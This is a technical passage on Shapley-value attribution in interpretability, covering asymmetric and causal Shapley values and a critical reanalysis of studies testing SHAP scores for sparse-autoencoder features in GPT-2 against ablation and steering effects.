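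The corrected scores are harder to apply to components, because the guarantee must cover every value a feature can take, and activations have no agreed list of possible values. But the guarantee is well defined if each component can only be on or off. It then requires the behaviour to occur in every coalition that contains S. The usual circuit test is weaker because it only checks the case where everything outside S is off. Suppose component a produces an output, h suppresses it, and g blocks h. The set {a} passes the usual test because g and h are both off, but it fails the guarantee because h suppresses the output when it is on and g is off. The set {a, g} passes in every case because g always blocks h.

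### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses knowledge about which features cause which. It drops the symmetry axiom and averages over only some of the orders in which features can join. In its main application, causes always join before their effects. A cause then gets credit for the information it carries about its effects, which get credit only for what they add. With no causal knowledge, all orders count equally and the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

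Kumar and colleagues consider this as a remedy for redundant features. If C is a copy that B causes, C joins only after B, so it adds nothing and scores zero. If the three permitted orders count equally, the other scores don't return to what they were without C, contrary to what the paper says. In the example with A, B and C, A gets 5/12 and B gets 1/3, while both had 3/8 without C. Kumar and colleagues also regard the method's sensitivity to prior knowledge as a serious limitation.

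*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) keeps the average over all feature orderings but changes the value function. It defines v(S) as the expected prediction after an intervention sets the features in S and the remaining features respond according to the causal relations between features. A feature therefore gets credit for both its direct effect on the prediction and its effects through other features.

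Asymmetric and symmetric causal Shapley values can differ when a causal link is uncertain. In one example, two features each have an ordinary Shapley value of about −1/4. If the user declares that feature 1 causes feature 2, but the link has zero strength, the asymmetric values change to about 0 and −1/2, while the symmetric causal values stay at about −1/4 each. Adding a link that has no effect should not change an explanation, so this example favours the symmetric version when links may be weak.

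Both variants need information that the trained model doesn't contain. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for both, the user must supply at least a partial causal order of the features. For causal Shapley values, the user must also specify which groups of features are confounded, meaning that they share a hidden cause. Errors in this information make the scores wrong.

A network's architecture determines the causal order of its activations. Each activation follows from the input and earlier activations, so there are no hidden causes once the input is fixed. The scores still depend on the choice of game. In the earlier two-component chain, where a feeds b and b feeds the output, asymmetric values switch a on first. If components are ablated, b gets the whole score, because switching a on has no effect while b is off. If activations are restored in a corrupted run, a gets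 the whole score, because b then copies the restored signal.

The restoration experiment has the same form as Heskes and colleagues' value function, since the experimenter sets the components in S and the others respond. Its ordinary Shapley values are therefore causal Shapley values for the components. In the chain, each component gets 1/2. Similarly, Frye and colleagues say that ordinary Shapley values suffice for work that treats the calculation from inputs to output as the causal process. They intend asymmetric Shapley values for causal relations in the data.

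### Choosing the measurement

The highest-scoring components may not be sufficient for a behaviour. Suppose an output requires two steps, either of two heads can perform the first, and any of three other heads can perform the second. The first two heads have Shapley values of 0.3 each and the other three about 0.13 each, and the Banzhaf values give the same order. Keeping only the two highest-scoring heads eliminates the output, because neither can perform the second step. Keeping one head of each kind preserves it. The scores can help in choosing which sets to test, but only measuring v(S) shows whether a set is sufficient.

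No single ablation can determine how to divide credit for a joint result among the components. The shares have to add up to the whole result, and the Shapley value is the natural choice if its other axioms also seem reasonable. It is a rule for dividing the output, so it shouldn't be used to predict how much the output will change when a component is removed.

| Question | Measurement | Main caution |
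|---|---|---|
| What happens if I remove this component? | Leave-one-out effect, v(N) − v(N∖{i}) | Close to zero if a substitute takes over |
| What happens if I remove these components together? | Joint removal, v(N) − v(N∖X) | Adding separate scores can give a very different answer |
| Which small set is enough to keep the behaviour? | v(S) for each candidate set, then for coalitions that add other components to it | A top-ranked set may contain several copies and miss another necessary part |
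| How should the output be divided among the components? | Shapley value | Idle backups can receive a share |
| How much does a component matter when others are missing at random? | Banzhaf value, or its weighted version for a chosen share of missing components | Describes that experiment, which may be far from the intact network |
| Does a component ever have an effect? | Size of its individual marginal contributions, ignoring sign | Rare effects may escape a small sample |
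| What does a component add directly in the intact run? | Direct effect, with later components frozen | Leaves out effects that pass through later components |
| What happens if I change an activation slightly? | Gradient, or repeated runs at several values | The gradient is exact only for infinitesimal changes |

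## Tests of SHAP scores for sparse-autoencoder features

SHAP scores for SAE features are easy to compute after training a small classifier on the features, because the SHAP software can then treat each feature as an ordinary input. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this for GPT-2 Small and compared the scores with the effects of ablating and steering the same features in the language model. The correlations were weak, but the Shapley formula may not be the reason, because the scores come from a game defined on the classifier, while the interventions act on the language model.

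### The experiment

The study used sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and an SAE that splits the activation after layer 7 into 32,768 features. It went as follows:

1. Run GPT-2 on each sentence and record the SAE features at the last token.
2. Train two probes, which are small classifiers that predict the label from the features. One is linear. The other has a hidden layer of 32 neurons and uses only 116 features, those with a nonzero weight in the linear probe that are active in at least 5 per cent of sentences.
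3. Compute each feature's SHAP scores on 2,000 new sentences, with 100 training sentences as the background, and average them with their signs.
4. Steer GPT-2 by raising one feature's coefficient, in proportion to that feature's usual size when active. In other runs, ablate the feature by setting it to zero.
5. Measure the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful" as the next word.

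The linear probe classified 76.1 per cent of sentences correctly and the nonlinear one 73.5 per cent. SHAP scores are exact for the linear probe, but the study approximated them with DeepSHAP for the nonlinear one.

The table gives rank correlations between scores and steering effects at the last token, over all 116 features. "Size" ignores signs and "direction" keeps them. An asterisk marks results that remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

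| Score | Linear, size | Linear, direction | Nonlinear, size | Nonlinear, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.256* | −0.054 | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Gradient times input | 0.256* | −0.054 | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* | −0.011 | no sign |

The first three methods are identical for a linear probe, so the four asterisks in the linear columns represent only two findings. With 116 features, a correlation of 0.256 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.42.

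Xie and Al-Moubayed also drew 20 of the 116 features at random, ten times. None of the 150 resulting tests was significant after correction, which they take as a sign that the associations depend on the sample. But with 20 features, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant even before correction. For the linear probe, the correlation between SHAP and effect size averaged 0.264 over the ten draws, about the same as in the full set. The draws were too small to detect an association of that size. They also all came from the same 116 features, so they can't be used to check whether the association holds for other features.

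### Why the averaged scores have arbitrary signs

For a linear probe with weight wⱼ on feature j, the average of the feature's SHAP scores over sentences is

Φⱼ = wⱼ · (mean activation in the 2,000 sentences − mean activation in the 100 background sentences)

Both samples come from the same collection, so the two means differ only by chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and a mean activation of 0.50 in the 2,000 sentences. If its mean in the background is 0.47, it scores 0.06. If another random background had a mean of 0.53, the feature would score −0.06, although neither the probe nor GPT-2 had changed.

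Xie and Al-Moubayed use this formula to check their code, but it also undermines the test of direction. A correlation of −0.054 is about what random signs would produce, so it isn't evidence that SHAP gets directions wrong.

The nonlinear probe has the same problem. Scoring sentence A against sentence B gives the negative of scoring B against A, because swapping them only exchanges each coalition with its complement. The scores therefore cancel when averaged over many pairs from the same collection. DeepSHAP has this symmetry too in a network with one hidden layer, so the figure of −0.157 is no more informative.

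The correlations with effect size are also hard to interpret. Chance differences between the two means tend to be larger for features whose activations vary more. Those features often have larger activations when active, and the experiment steered features with larger activations more strongly. Some or all of the 0.256 correlation could therefore reflect the scale of a feature's activations, and ranking the features by scale alone would be a useful comparison. The study did test steering features by equal amounts, but only on a sample of 20.

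### Scores for single sentences

Per-sentence scores avoid this cancellation. For each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated, one at a time, the 20 features with the largest scores on that sentence and the 20 with the largest averaged scores. They then correlated both kinds of score with the effects of the ablations.

| Probe and comparison | Per-sentence scores | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
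| Linear, size, all candidates | 0.414 | −0.269 |
| Linear, size, active features only | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear, direction, active features only | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Nonlinear, size, all candidates | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Nonlinear, size, active features only | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Nonlinear, direction, active features only | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Per-sentence scores predict effect size far better than averaged scores only when inactive features are included. About 23 of the 116 candidate features are active in a typical sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Unlike averaged scores, per-sentence scores automatically reflect which features are active in a particular sentence. Among active features, their advantage disappears for the linear probe and reverses for the nonlinear one. A different check kept all the candidates and controlled statistically for activation. The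 per-sentence scores still had correlations of 0.184 and 0.150 with effect size, so they may contain a little information about it beyond how active a feature is.

According to the study, per-sentence scores still have a real advantage over averaged scores in predicting the direction of effects. Their correlation with the effects is positive but weak, and most of the gap comes from the negative correlations of the averaged scores. All 100 sentences share one list of averaged scores, so if the signs in that list oppose the true effects by chance, they will do so in many sentences. The tiny p-values don't reflect this because they are calculated as if the sentences were independent. Repeating the comparison with several backgrounds would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

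There are still good reasons to score sentences separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines how consistent a feature's effects are across contexts, and cites earlier work in which steering sometimes pushed a model in the opposite direction from the one intended. Averaging the scores would hide such reversals even if each score were right.

### Edited sentences

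Nobody knows which features should matter in natural sentences, so a low correlation could mean that either the scores or the test is faulty. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore made edits with a known effect on sentiment. They deleted the only sentiment word from some sentences and added a clause of the form "it was [word]" to neutral ones. GPT-2's readout moved in the expected direction for 77 per cent of deletions and 70 per cent of insertions.

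They then tested whether the scores identify the features whose activations the edit had changed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature has a higher score than a randomly chosen other feature, so 0.5 is chance.

| Edit | Per-sentence SHAP | Averaged SHAP | Probe weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment inserted | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Sentiment deleted | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

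Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. The position of the edit may also matter, since the inserted clause always comes at the end, next to the token where the probe reads the features, while a deleted word can be anywhere. The clause also always has the same form, so it probably changes many of the same features each time. That would explain why one fixed list of averaged scores does as well as scores computed for each sentence. Appending a neutral clause, such as "it was long", would show how much of the 0.792 is due to sentiment.

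The study measured effects on the output, as distinct from changes in activation, by ablating features in the edited sentences and recording how much each one contributed to the edit's effect. These contributions had a correlation with per-sentence SHAP of 0.536 for insertions and 0.254 for deletions. The test puts deletions at a disadvantage because a feature that the deletion has switched off can't be ablated further.

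### Scores for a probe and scores for the model

These SHAP scores use the probe's output as the value function, but the interventions measure GPT-2's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this deliberately, because the explanation is supposed to be about the language model. A score can therefore be exactly correct for the probe and still fail the test.

For the linear probe, the Shapley formula can't be the cause of the mismatch, because Banzhaf values and leave-one-out effects would be identical to the Shapley values.

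A probe can also rely on features that the model does not use. Suppose one feature's activation is s + n, where s is sentiment and n is unrelated variation, and another feature's activation is n alone. The best linear probe subtracts the second from the first, which leaves s. The probe uses both features, so SHAP correctly attributes its output to both. But if GPT-2 uses only the first, ablating the second does not change GPT-2's output.

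In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found a similar split for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They tested directions ranging from the plain difference between the two classes' average activations to a version that, like the probe in the example, is adjusted for variation within each class. Directions closer to the plain difference steered better, while more adjusted ones detected the concept better. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. How a probe is trained may also matter. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes trained without regularization, a penalty on large weights, favour features that are unfaithful under intervention.

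*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured how ablating SAE features affected both a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B and the model's answers. It ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights, and again by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". About 12 per cent of the top features appeared in both lists. Ablating 16 shared features flipped the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements, compared with 6 per cent for 16 features that ranked highly only in the probe list and 1 per cent for random features. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as ablating the shared ones. On held-out statements, the gap in flipped answers was smaller, at 12.2 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only features.

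One of their results is more encouraging for scores based on a probe. Ablating the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's output, taking their activations into account, flipped 17.6 per cent of answers. Ablating the 16 features closest to the probe's direction flipped only 6.1 per cent. A SHAP score for a linear probe also takes activation into account, so it may predict a feature's effect on the model better than closeness to the probe's direction alone.

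The model's own gradients predict the effects of ablating features much better than linear probes do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared probes with attribution patching, which uses those gradients, on four pairs of models and SAEs. Among ablations that had any effect, attribution patching predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probes in 17 to 35 per cent. The probes scored below 50 per cent partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong, and a probe that reads only the last token predicts zero for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens. But when Guo and colleagues steered features to five times their largest observed activation, the gradient estimates were wrong by more than half in most cases.

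Guo and colleagues split the gap between a probe's prediction and the gradient estimate into three parts:

- the difference between the slope that the probe fits across prompts and the model's average sensitivity to small changes
- the effects of correlated features or other token positions, which the probe's slope absorbs but the intervention doesn't touch
- for ablation, the tendency of a feature's activation and the model's sensitivity to it to vary together

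In the example of the second part, two features are always equal and the output depends only on the second feature. A probe on the first feature predicts an effect of 1, but steering that feature has no effect. All three parts can be estimated with one backward pass per prompt.

The best score for predicting an effect also depends on the kind of intervention. Steering adds a fixed amount to a feature, which changes a linear probe's output by the weight times that amount, whatever the feature's activation was. The weight, not the SHAP score, should therefore predict the effect of steering, and in GPT-2 it was the only score that predicted the effect's direction. *FlyHack* (2026) reports a related result from a model of the fly's visual system, where the researchers could remove each connection in turn. Their scores predicted the sizes of the effects better when the scores and the removals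 used the same replacement value, although the most important connections ranked highly either way.

Even when no probe is involved, a feature that responds to a concept in the input may not produce that concept in the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores features separately for these two roles. It finds that features with high output scores steer much better, while those with high input scores are relatively ineffective even when they look relevant.

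### Agreement among methods

For the nonlinear probe, the three attribution methods agreed with one another far more than with the interventions. Rank correlations between their absolute scores were 0.42 for SHAP and gradient times input, 0.62 for SHAP and integrated gradients, and 0.80 for the two gradient methods. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of causal faithfulness.

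All three methods explain the same probe and use the same 100 background sentences, so they share any errors that arise if the probe relies on features that GPT-2 ignores or if the background is unrepresentative. Their agreement is therefore mainly evidence that their different approximations haven't changed the ranking much. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret when methods define the game differently. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which explanation is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

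Some researchers nevertheless treat disagreement between methods as a fault to remove. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) apply six methods, including a gradient-based version of SHAP, to a language model fine-tuned to detect Alzheimer's disease, with and without an SAE. They train a second network to produce scores close to a weighted average of the six, and judge these scores by how sparse they are and how little they change when the input changes slightly. In the two-class task, instability was about 5.6 for one of the original methods and between 1.0 and 1.6 for the second network's scores.

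Stability can't show that the scores are right, because a fixed list of scores would be perfectly stable even if the scores were wrong. The average also includes feature ablation, the only one of the six methods that removes features and measures the result. Ablation would be more useful as a test of the other five.

### A design that separates the sources of error

An experimenter could measure each source of error separately in a small game. The players would be 16 active SAE features at one layer and token, and the experimenter would compute v(S) for all 65,536 coalitions twice, once with a nonlinear probe's output as the readout and once with the language model's logit difference. For 100 sentences, this takes about 6.6 million passes through the language model, or just under two hours at 1,000 passes per second, and the probe adds negligible compute.

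Both games should use the same replacement value and leave all other features unchanged. They should also keep the reconstruction error by subtracting the missing features from the original activation, as Ma and colleagues do in their game on the language model itself. A formula in *MinShap* (2026) instead rebuilds the activation from the remaining features, which loses the error.

| Compare | With | What a difference measures |
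|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP scores for the probe | Exact Shapley values for the probe | Error from the approximation |
| Exact Shapley values for the probe | Exact Shapley values for the model | Explaining the probe instead of the model |
| Exact Shapley values for the model | Leave-one-out effects in the model | Interactions between features |
| Leave-one-out effects in the model | Steering effects in the model | The kind of intervention |
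| Averaged scores from one background | Averaged scores from another | Chance in the choice of background |

A difference in the third row isn't an error, because redundant features should have larger Shapley values than leave-one-out effects. *Many Are My Names* (2026) warns that ablating a single SAE feature often understates its role, both because of this redundancy and because the model can recover the same information from other tokens. The full table of coalitions is therefore the right standard for judging a Shapley value, rather than single ablations.

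The experiment also needs a case with a known answer. If the second game uses the probe's output instead of the language model's, the second row should show no difference. Such checks catch mistakes like the one described in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), where a steering test pushed a feature in the wrong direction and measured an effect of exactly zero because the output couldn't go any lower.

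Xie and Al-Moubayed tested one small model, one SAE, one layer and one task. Repeating the comparisons in other models and layers would show whether the same source of error dominates there too. If most of the mismatch is in the second row, researchers should compute the scores directly on the language model, because a more accurate SHAP algorithm won't help.
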